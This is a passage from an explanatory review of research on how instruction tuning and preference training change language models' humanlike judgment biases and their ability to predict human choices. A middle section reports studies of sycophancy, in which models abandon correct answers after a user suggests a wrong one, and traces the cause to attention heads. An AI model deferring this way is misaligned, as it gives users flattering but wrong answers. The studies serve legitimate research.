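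Another objection is that the researchers read the answers of base and tuned models differently. Tuned models wrote their answers out. For base models, the researchers divided each possible answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, to correct for the model's general tendency to favor some answers, and recorded the answer with the highest ratio. Suppose a base model gives "Option 2" 55% and "Option 1" 45% after the full prompt, but 60% and 40% after "Answer:" alone. The ratios are 0.92 for Option 2 and 1.13 for Option 1, so the researchers would record Option 1.

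The correction evidently didn't stop DaVinci from picking the last option. But in small trials on tuned models, the same correction gave results similar to reading the models' text, so the method of reading the answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Itzhak and colleagues also checked whether base models scored low because they couldn't follow the format. Before the test question, they added a few example questions with answers, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. For the belief test, the examples were simple arithmetic arguments. The base models' scores stayed low except for Mistral's certainty score, which rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. A few questions about unrelated choices therefore raised Mistral's score about as much as instruction tuning did. A single example also cut DaVinci-003's certainty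 score from 0.67 to 0.43, which shows how much these scores depend on the prompt.

There is less evidence on preference training. In this study it comes from one comparison, in which the certainty score rose from 0.24 for DaVinci-002 to 0.67 for DaVinci-003. OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained the two models, and Itzhak and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether RLHF alone caused the increase. DaVinci and DaVinci-002 may also differ in more than instruction tuning. The other two families are better evidence on instruction tuning, because Flan-T5's training is public and Mistral-Instruct went through instruction tuning alone, though its developers didn't disclose the datasets.

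Other tests have given the opposite result. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

### Swapping the instruction data

A bias that appears after tuning may come from the instruction data, or the base model may already have had a tendency that tuning made visible. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these possibilities by swapping the instruction data used to tune two base models.

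They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The developers of OLMo-7B had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. The developers of T5-11B had tuned it on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a format of one instruction and one answer. The researchers picked this pair because tuning had moved some of their bias scores in opposite directions:

| Model | Certainty | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid |
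|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, base | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, tuned | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0.53 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The two falls in OLMo's scores are an exception to the claim that instruction tuning adds human biases. The base model had almost no bias to remove, and tuning left it with biases in the opposite direction to people's. Its belief scores may not reflect beliefs. If the tuned model simply called arguments about real things "invalid" more often than arguments about nonsense words, it would do worse on valid arguments about real things and better on invalid ones, which matches the −0.32 and the 0.53.

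The researchers then tuned both base models on both datasets, three times for each combination, which made 12 new models. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model (a method known as LoRA) and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The three runs for each combination differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights.

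They gave each model a score on 32 biases, including framing and anchoring. Thirty came from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, in which the model plays a manager making decisions. In one scenario, a quality manager decides how much of the testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The benchmark scores the difference between the control answer a₁ and the treatment answer a₂ like this:

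$$\text{score} = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If the model allocates 50% in the control prompt and 70% in the treatment prompt, k is −1 and the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. The other two scores, certainty and belief-valid, came from the earlier paper. Itzhak and colleagues chose them because OLMo and T5 differed on them, and left out belief-invalid, which had risen in both models. That choice slightly favors the conclusion that the base model matters most, but it affects only one score out of more than 30.

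These are the certainty and belief-valid scores of the 12 models:

| Base model | Instruction data | Certainty, by seed | Belief-valid, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |

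On belief-valid, every model built on OLMo has a negative bias score and every model built on T5 has a positive one, whichever data the researchers used. If the instruction data had determined the sign, the two models tuned on Flan would have had the same sign. The size of the bias is less stable. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50, while the three new versions scored about 0.10, perhaps because they trained on far fewer examples or because LoRA changes a model less.

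The certainty scores are much noisier. The score for OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 varies from −0.15 to 0.16 depending only on the seed, a wider range than the gap between T5 and Flan-T5 in the 2023 paper. That paper tested one copy of each tuned model, so chance in training could explain some of its smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain the largest ones, such as the rise in the certainty score from 0.00 to 0.67 across the DaVinci models.

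Most of the 32 biases were also weak. The researchers treat benchmark scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the average scores of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 show a human bias in 9 of the 30 benchmark tests, a reversed bias in 4 and no clear bias in 17. If instruction tuning made models broadly humanlike in their errors, one would expect more of the tests to show a human bias.

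### Bias vectors and clusters

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a "bias vector", a point in 32-dimensional space. Two models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers grouped the points by base model, then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping separated them.

Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

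$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 if they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

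Grouping the models by base model scored clearly better than grouping them at random, and it matched the score of an algorithm that searched for two groups without using any information about training. Grouping by instruction data was not significantly better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

The comparison supports them, but 0.104 is a low silhouette. Models built on different base models were only about 12% farther apart than models built on the same one. Most of the differences between the models therefore came from other sources, including the random seed. Instruction data also had a detectable effect when the researchers compared models using a separate score for each scenario, about 6,000 per model, instead of one score per bias. The silhouettes were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both better than chance.

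"Pretraining" here includes architecture and size as well as training text. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in all three, so it is unclear from the experiment which difference produced their different biases.

The researchers repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B by training all the weights on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on LoRA, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping would turn up in one random shuffle out of ten. Also, one developer had tuned all three Mistral models and others had tuned the Llama 2 models, so the difference between the base models could partly come from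 how these developers trained them.

### How tuning can bring out a bias that was already there

The cross-tuning results are compatible with the finding that tuning raises some bias scores. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which shows up in its answers. A base model may have learned from human writing to associate believable conclusions with good arguments. When asked whether an argument is valid, though, it may continue with another question or give the same answer every time, so the association has no visible effect. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer the question, and the association can then influence its answer, even if the instruction data contains no biased judgments.

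Whether this account is right matters to developers who want to reduce a bias. If a model learns the bias from instruction examples, they can look for those examples and remove them. But if tuning only brings out a bias the model already had, the bias could remain even after they thoroughly clean the instruction data.

Itzhak and colleagues assumed that the latent bias exists but didn't measure it. They published base-model scores for only three measures, all close to zero. They showed that the choice of base model predicts which biases appear after tuning, so the base model must contain something that affects the outcome. This could be a hidden bias or a difference in how the two base models respond to training.

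Work on a related error provides more direct evidence. Language models often give up a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue toward a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." Researchers measure this effect much as they measure the classic judgment biases, by comparing answers with and without the cue. It isn't one of those biases, though, and a user's opinion can sometimes be a reason to reconsider.

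Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and tuned models identical prompts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, while the tuned version did so about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the tuned one. They concluded that tuning was largely responsible for the switching.

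A few months later, three of the same researchers reached a different conclusion. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that four of six base models rarely answered questions correctly when the prompt used the chat format of the tuned models, so there were few correct answers for the cues to change. With plain-text prompts, which both kinds of model can handle, base models often followed the cues, and tuning significantly lowered the rate in four of the six families. The rate rose only in OLMo-2, from 0.33 to 0.43, and that increase wasn't significant when the researchers scored the answers from the generated text.

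After tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, the Llama base model followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had roughly the same effect. Without any tuning, putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue in the prompt raised the rate of following cues from 0.22 to 0.69 on questions where a tuned model gave in. None of these examples showed a model deferring to a wrong suggestion, so the model must have picked up the tendency earlier.

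Evidence from inside the models supports this. Gupta and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Copying the base model's weights for these heads into a tuned model hardly changed how often it followed cues. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found heads that carry a stated opinion in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model, so post-training amplified a mechanism that pretraining had created.

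The parallel with Itzhak and colleagues' base models is imperfect, because those models were given plain questions ending in "Answer:", so an unfamiliar chat format can't explain their low scores. Weakness at the tasks might explain them, and Mistral's jump in the certainty test after a few examples looks much like the effect of the eight turns of dialogue.

### Biases that grow after instruction tuning

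In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3 7B, from instruction tuning through preference training, which neither of Itzhak and colleagues' papers does. Vo and colleagues studied a different kind of bias by asking for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly or number. They counted a prompt as biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. They called the bias deep if the answer also tended to persist when they embedded the question in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not.

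| Olmo 3 7B after | Deep | Shallow | All biased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| DPO | – | – | 46.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Deep biases barely increased after pretraining, while shallow ones grew almost fivefold. The instruction-tuned model's deepest biases matched the base model's top answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest. If judgment biases follow the same pattern, tuning would add many that depend on a particular wording and leave the robust ones mostly unchanged, so both of Itzhak and colleagues' papers could be partly right. But always naming the monarch butterfly isn't a human judgment bias, and nobody has sorted the decoy or certainty effect by depth.

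The effect of the later stages depends on what they reward. Gupta and colleagues tested models after DPO and again after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and the effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests. That final stage rewards answers that a program can check, so pressure to please human raters can't be the direct cause of the increase. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a preference for harmless options stayed flat in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct through instruction tuning, then rose sharply at DPO. It didn't appear in a Think model whose DPO data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct. Preference training can therefore add a tendency that the base model didn't show, at least for a moral preference that the training data directly rewards.

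*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in Olmo 3 models' risky choices from either DPO or reinforcement learning. Of these tests, it is the closest to a test of the certainty effect, and its result counts against reading DaVinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 as a general effect of preference training. But the comparison starts after instruction tuning, so it doesn't show what that earlier stage did.

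The cross-tuning experiment covered only instruction tuning, on models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that are small and old by current standards. Larger models may behave differently. If a base model already answers such questions well, its bias would show before tuning, leaving less for tuning to bring out. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found something like this in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The base and tuned models were both far too optimistic about research proposals, recognizing only 19.0% and 19.2%, respectively, of those that experts had rated as unsound.

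But a recent base model may already show some effects of instruction tuning. In the experiment with identical prompts, Qwen2.5 7B was the only family whose base model followed cues more often than the tuned version, about 5,580 times versus 3,680. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. If they did the same for Qwen3.5, its base model could have learned to respond like an assistant before instruction tuning began.

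## The case that post-training makes models less like people

Early evidence suggested that preference training (RLHF) makes models more like people, which would fit the finding that tuning raises some bias scores. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments. In one, the model pumps up an imaginary balloon to earn rewards and loses them all if it pops. The researchers summarized each model's choices in ten numbers, such as how much risk it took and how strongly it preferred money now to more money later, and compared them with people's. Models with RLHF were 11.7% closer to people on average than models without it. They looked about twice as close on a two-dimensional map of the results, but the researchers note that the mapping method is mainly for visualization.

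This test compared different models rather than the same models before and after RLHF. The RLHF group included GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, while the other group was mostly Llama 2 variants and included some instruction-tuned models. Models too weak to follow an experiment often behave unlike people in it, so the RLHF group may have looked more humanlike partly because it contained better models. None of the seven best-known models was humanlike on most of the ten measures. In the balloon task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version performed equally well but took opposite approaches to risk.

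Three of the four researchers behind that study also worked on the 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues, which came to the opposite conclusion.

### Predicting what people answered

Binz and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute transcripts of their experiments. The resulting dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics such as risky choice, memory, learning from rewards and moral judgment.

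Each transcript records one person's whole session. In one experiment, people see strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is a real word and another if it isn't. The language model predicts each key press from the instructions, the strings shown so far and the person's earlier key presses. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of the person's actual key presses, so lower is better.

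In almost every comparison, base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people better than versions that developers had trained to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The average effect size was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for vision training.

All the models received the transcripts as plain text, without the chat format that developers use for assistants. The assistants did even worse with the chat format, so its absence doesn't explain their poor results.

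The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, so all three averages are below his threshold for a small effect. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model would be worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time.

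A difference this small can still be very consistent, because d divides the average difference by the variation between participants, and some people are much easier to predict than others. Suppose a base model scores 0.40, 0.80 and 1.20 on three participants, and the tuned version scores 0.45, 0.85 and 1.25. The tuned version is worse for every participant, but the standard deviation across participants is 0.40, so d is only 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. The actual results are similar, with a small loss nearly everywhere.

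The loss also varies by type of experiment. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, the average effect ranged from 0.06 in economic games to 0.18 in psycholinguistics, with reasoning at 0.12. The psycholinguistic experiments cover tasks such as recognizing words and judging grammar, so the largest loss has little to do with judgment biases.

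For reasoning tasks, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The averages are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they combine the answers people got right with those they got wrong. The reasoning experiments also include tasks such as spotting phishing emails, where people can make mistakes without showing any of the classic biases.

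### Newer generations

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown over four generations of Qwen. The average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models got better at predicting people.

The gap can widen even if newer assistants predict people as well as older ones did, or better, because base models may have improved faster. The trend still shows that post-training increasingly fails to preserve pretraining's gains in predicting people.

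The gap between base models and assistants has grown even though developers now include instruction data in pretraining. One might expect that data to make base models behave more like assistants, which would shrink the gap.

Larger base models seem to predict people's responses better. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested base models on 18 Psych-201 experiments. A tenfold increase in size lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.118 for Qwen3 and 0.204 for Llama 3. The most accurate model that Binz and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 72B, was also large. Its negative log-likelihood of 1.557 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to the answer a person actually gave. This is better than it sounds, because some experiments let people respond with any word.

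### Overconfidence and changed answers

A tuned model could predict people's answers less accurately only because its probabilities are too extreme, like the imaginary model that gave 99% to an answer only 70% of people chose. Its most probable answer would still be the one most people gave.

To check whether overconfidence alone explained the tuned models' worse fit to people's choices, Binz and colleagues counted how often a model's most probable answer matched the person's in experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence would not change that count, but it was lower for the tuned models, so post-training must also change which answer is most probable. The test doesn't show how much of the worse fit comes from changed answers and how much from overconfidence.

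Overconfidence should hurt predictions most when people disagree, and *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares models' answers with the distribution of answers in groups of people, found this pattern. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (the answers split evenly). With two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. Instruction tuning could therefore improve or worsen a model's fit depending on which questions a researcher chooses.

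Binz and colleagues also tested whether assistants predict people better when told whom they are predicting, and found almost no difference. They gave the models interview-style answers about each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and tuned models, and was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior. Such descriptions might still help a model match a group's overall answers, which the test did not measure.

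### Training a model to predict people

Further training can also improve the fit. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that an earlier team led by Binz trained on Psych-101, a smaller dataset with about 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. On experiments in Psych-201 that were new to it, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than it had before this training, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is twice the loss from reasoning training, though still a small effect by Cohen's convention.

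Centaur was trained to predict human choices, which is also what the test measures. The result therefore suggests that the loss in ordinary assistants comes from what developers train them to do, rather than from additional training itself. It leaves open whether one model could be both a good assistant and a good predictor of people.

Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller base models in the same way. On new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 predicted people better than the best untrained model in the study, Qwen3 14B. On the 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three did. The comparison is demanding because most of the 14 were much smaller than Qwen3 14B, so they could improve with training and still not overtake it. Still, the result suggests that much of what models learn from such training is specific to the kinds of experiment in the data.

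A model may also predict people well for uninteresting reasons. If someone has pressed the same key ten times in a row, a model can predict the eleventh press without using the question. Oh and Gobet cite two studies in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the task instructions or left only the person's previous choices.

But their own tests showed that previous choices alone can't explain how well the models predict people. When they replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders but kept the choices, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training, and their accuracy fell below chance. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the claims made for Centaur, argues that judging such a model requires examining its training data closely. Neither objection changes the finding that Centaur predicts choices better,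 but both count against treating it as a theory of how people think.

### Repeated games

The largest gaps between base and tuned models come from games in which people react to each other over several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game.

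In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale regardless of product quality. The negotiation game is about the price of a single item. The matrix games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

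The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to a choice such as "accept", then calculated its correlation with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison:

| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
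| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The table covers only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 model pairs in each of four games). Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still had a clear lead, winning 380 comparisons and losing 100, but the ratio fell from almost ten to one to just under four to one.

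The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models won about five times as often as tuned ones, whether both got plain text or both got the tuned model's chat format. Changing the instructions made little difference either. Base models won at least 92% of the comparisons whether the researchers asked the models to predict what a human would do or to play someone selfish, fair-minded or emotional.

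The gap was larger in bigger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In negotiation it rose from 0.35 to 0.43, and in the matrix games from 0.04 to 0.11.

Shapira and colleagues expected the gap between base and tuned models to grow with size, reasoning that larger base models learn more about human behavior, so tuning can remove more. Their results for individual models don't always fit. In bargaining, the correlation fell after tuning from 0.45 to −0.03 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.39 to −0.27 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gap was wider for the larger model because its tuned version did much worse, but its base version predicted people slightly worse than the smaller one did. The gap was also wider for the related Llama 3.2 1B (0.63) than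 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.48), so the trend doesn't hold for every step up in size.

These losses aren't directly comparable with the average of 0.06 that The Decoder gives for economic games in Psych-201, although they look far bigger. The losses are differences in correlations, while the 0.06 is a difference in log-likelihood divided by the spread of the scores. The Psych-201 category also mixes repeated games with other kinds.

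### Where tuned models do better

The advantage of base models depends on there being a history of play:

| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
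| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In negotiation and persuasion, the tuned models' first-round leads are small enough to be due to chance. The lead in bargaining is too large to be due to chance, and so are the leads in the last two rows, which come from separate datasets. The one-shot data covered 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and tuned models won most comparisons in all 12 types of game. The lottery data covered 1,001 choices between two gambles.

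Shapira and colleagues attribute this to how people behave in each setting. In a simple one-off decision, people often choose roughly as a normative theory recommends, and tuned models predict those choices well. Over several rounds, people return favors, retaliate and build reputations, and tuned models predict this behavior badly.

To test the first part, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, the combination of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, while tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and base models' at 0.28. This helps explain why tuned models fit people better in these games. Their better fit also rules out the idea that tuning simply damages a model's knowledge of human behavior, since tuned models should then do worse everywhere.

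But history may matter for another reason. Pretraining consists of continuing text, so base models may just be better at picking up a pattern in a transcript and extending it. In the first round there is no pattern to extend. A base model could have an advantage in later rounds without having learned anything special about retaliation or reputation. The same advantage could help base models on Psych-201, where the transcripts contain each person's earlier answers. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history, modeling the opponent or coping with unfamiliar situations. A test could give the models the same decisions with the earlier rounds shuffled or taken from another player.

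Most of the human players in these experiments were also playing against language models. In three of the four games, the researchers who collected the data didn't tell them this. People may treat an opponent that plays like a language model differently from one that plays like a person, though it isn't obvious why this would favor base models.

### How rewards could distort predictions

Shapira and colleagues trace the effect to the mathematics of preference training. RLHF tries to maximize a model's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. The solution to this problem is

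$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of giving response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and π*(x) is its probability after ideal training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward change the model more. The symbol ∝ means we multiply each starting probability by its reward factor, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

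Suppose a starting model gives cooperation a probability of 0.6 and defection 0.4, the reward for cooperating is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of cooperation start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which gives odds of about 11.1. The new probability of cooperation is

$$\frac{11.1}{11.1 + 1} \approx 0.92$$

The same reward has this effect at other starting points:

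| Probability of cooperation before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

If 60% of people cooperate, the starting model, which gives cooperation a probability of 0.6, has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67. The trained model scores 1.05, which is worse than a coin toss (0.69). But if 95% of people cooperate in another situation and the starting model still gives 0.6, training improves the score from 0.53 to 0.21. The formula can therefore account for both kinds of result, because raising the probability of approved behavior improves the score when nearly everyone behaves that way and worsens it when many people don't.

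This example doesn't fully explain some of the results. Its reward for cooperating is the same in every situation, so training doesn't change how the situations rank by probability of cooperation. Such training is unlikely to turn a correlation of 0.39 into one of −0.27, as happened with the large Llama model in bargaining. For that, the reward for accepting would have to be largest in the situations where people tend to refuse. This could happen if raters like agreeable answers to unfair offers, but the researchers didn't measure any rewards.

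The paper also uses "normative" for two different standards. It describes raters as approving of cooperative, fair answers, but its test on one-shot games measures closeness to the Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Rewarding cooperation would push a model away from the equilibrium in that game. Tuned models may have moved closer to the equilibrium overall because training also rewards correct solutions to textbook problems.

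Finally, the formula describes the ideal result of training with rewards. It doesn't cover instruction tuning, in which the model imitates examples, and most of the tuned models in the study had gone through both kinds of training. Raters usually judge an assistant's replies to users, so any effect on predictions about bargaining must be a side effect of learning to write those replies.

### Biases in conversation

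Psych-201 and the repeated games measure how well models predict people's choices in general. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) examines judgment biases specifically. In its experiment, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six decisions. Three of the decisions tested framing effects, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. For example, people choosing between two college jobs might learn that they already hold one.

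Before the choice, some participants answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare and remember figures. The harder conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects but didn't change status quo bias. People showed a statistically significant bias in 6 of the 12 combinations of six choices and two kinds of conversation.

The researchers then gave language models the participants' demographic details and conversations and asked them to respond as the participants. A model matched people in a case if both showed the bias or neither did. With only a minimal instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of the 12 cases and GPT-5 in 4. GPT-4.1 mini also matched people more often than GPT-5 mini, in 10 cases compared with 8. GPT-5 did worse than a model that showed the bias in every case, which would have matched people in 6.

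GPT-4.1 was better at reproducing which biases appeared, but it greatly exaggerated their size. In the college job problem after a simple conversation, the human effect was 0.46 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. That is about the gap between 50% and 72%. GPT-4.1's effect was 2.78, roughly the gap between 1% and 99%. In the risky-choice framing problem, also after a simple conversation, the effect was 0.21 for people and 1.77 for the model. This case counts as a mismatch because the human effect was too small to be significant, but effect sizes often differed greatly even in the cases counted as matches.

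Pilli and Nallur also checked whether the harder conversation changed the models' biases the way it changed people's. The rank correlation across the six choices was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and −0.77 for GPT-5. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and six choices are too few to answer the question.

None of this isolates the effect of post-training, because OpenAI hasn't released the base models of either family, and the two may also differ in size and pretraining. As in the Qwen models, the newer family was less like people. In both cases the newer models are also more capable, so it's hard to tell whether they lost the human pattern because of how developers tuned them or because they got better at the tasks.

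When the researchers told the models to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, GPT-5's matches with human results rose from 4 to 8. GPT-4.1's fell from 9 to 7 because it showed biases in five of the six cases where people had none. GPT-5 could evidently still produce human biases on request, but such a request only helps a researcher who already knows which biases people will show.

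## The case that preferences grow more humanlike while beliefs grow more accurate

Binz and colleagues suggested that training models for correct answers overwrites their humanlike mental shortcuts. If so, the effect should depend on whether a question has a correct answer. Bini and colleagues tested questions about preferences separately from questions about beliefs and found opposite trends.

### Sixteen classic questions

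The researchers asked each of 12 chat models 16 questions from psychology experiments, repeating each question 100 times. From each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), they chose a large model from 2023 or 2024, a smaller model that they treated as the same generation, and an older model. The Claude models, for example, were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2.

Six of the questions are about preferences over risk and time. One offers a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Waiting one more day earns $10 in both cases, but someone who discounts the future hyperbolically may take the $100 today and still choose the $110 in 31 days. Mazeika and colleagues had not checked for this reversal. In this test, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed in all 100 trials and Llama 3 70B in 93, while GPT-4 never did.

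The other ten questions are about beliefs, such as probabilities. In one, a town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born are boys? The answer is the small one, because percentages vary more in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital has about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. In the original experiment, most people said the hospitals would have about the same number.

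### Changes with generation and size

Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The other families' large models did not all do as well:

| Large model | Preference questions with mostly humanlike answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly correct answers (of 10) |
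|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Bini and colleagues then estimated the average differences across the four families, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: humanlike | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models minus older models | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
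| Larger newer models minus smaller ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in humanlike answers with size. The evidence is stronger that larger models were less rational about preferences than that they were more humanlike, because some of the lost rational answers moved into the "neither" category. Claude 3 Haiku was mostly rational on three preference questions and humanlike on the other three, whereas Claude 3 Opus was mostly rational on none and humanlike on four.

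Six questions is also a very small sample. Asking each one 100 times measures a model's answer to that question precisely but gives little evidence of how it would answer a seventh. If a model changes its answer to one question, its humanlike share moves by 17 points. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for repeated use of the same questions, but that adjustment is unreliable with only six of them. The ten belief questions are less varied than they look, since three test whether a model understands sample size.

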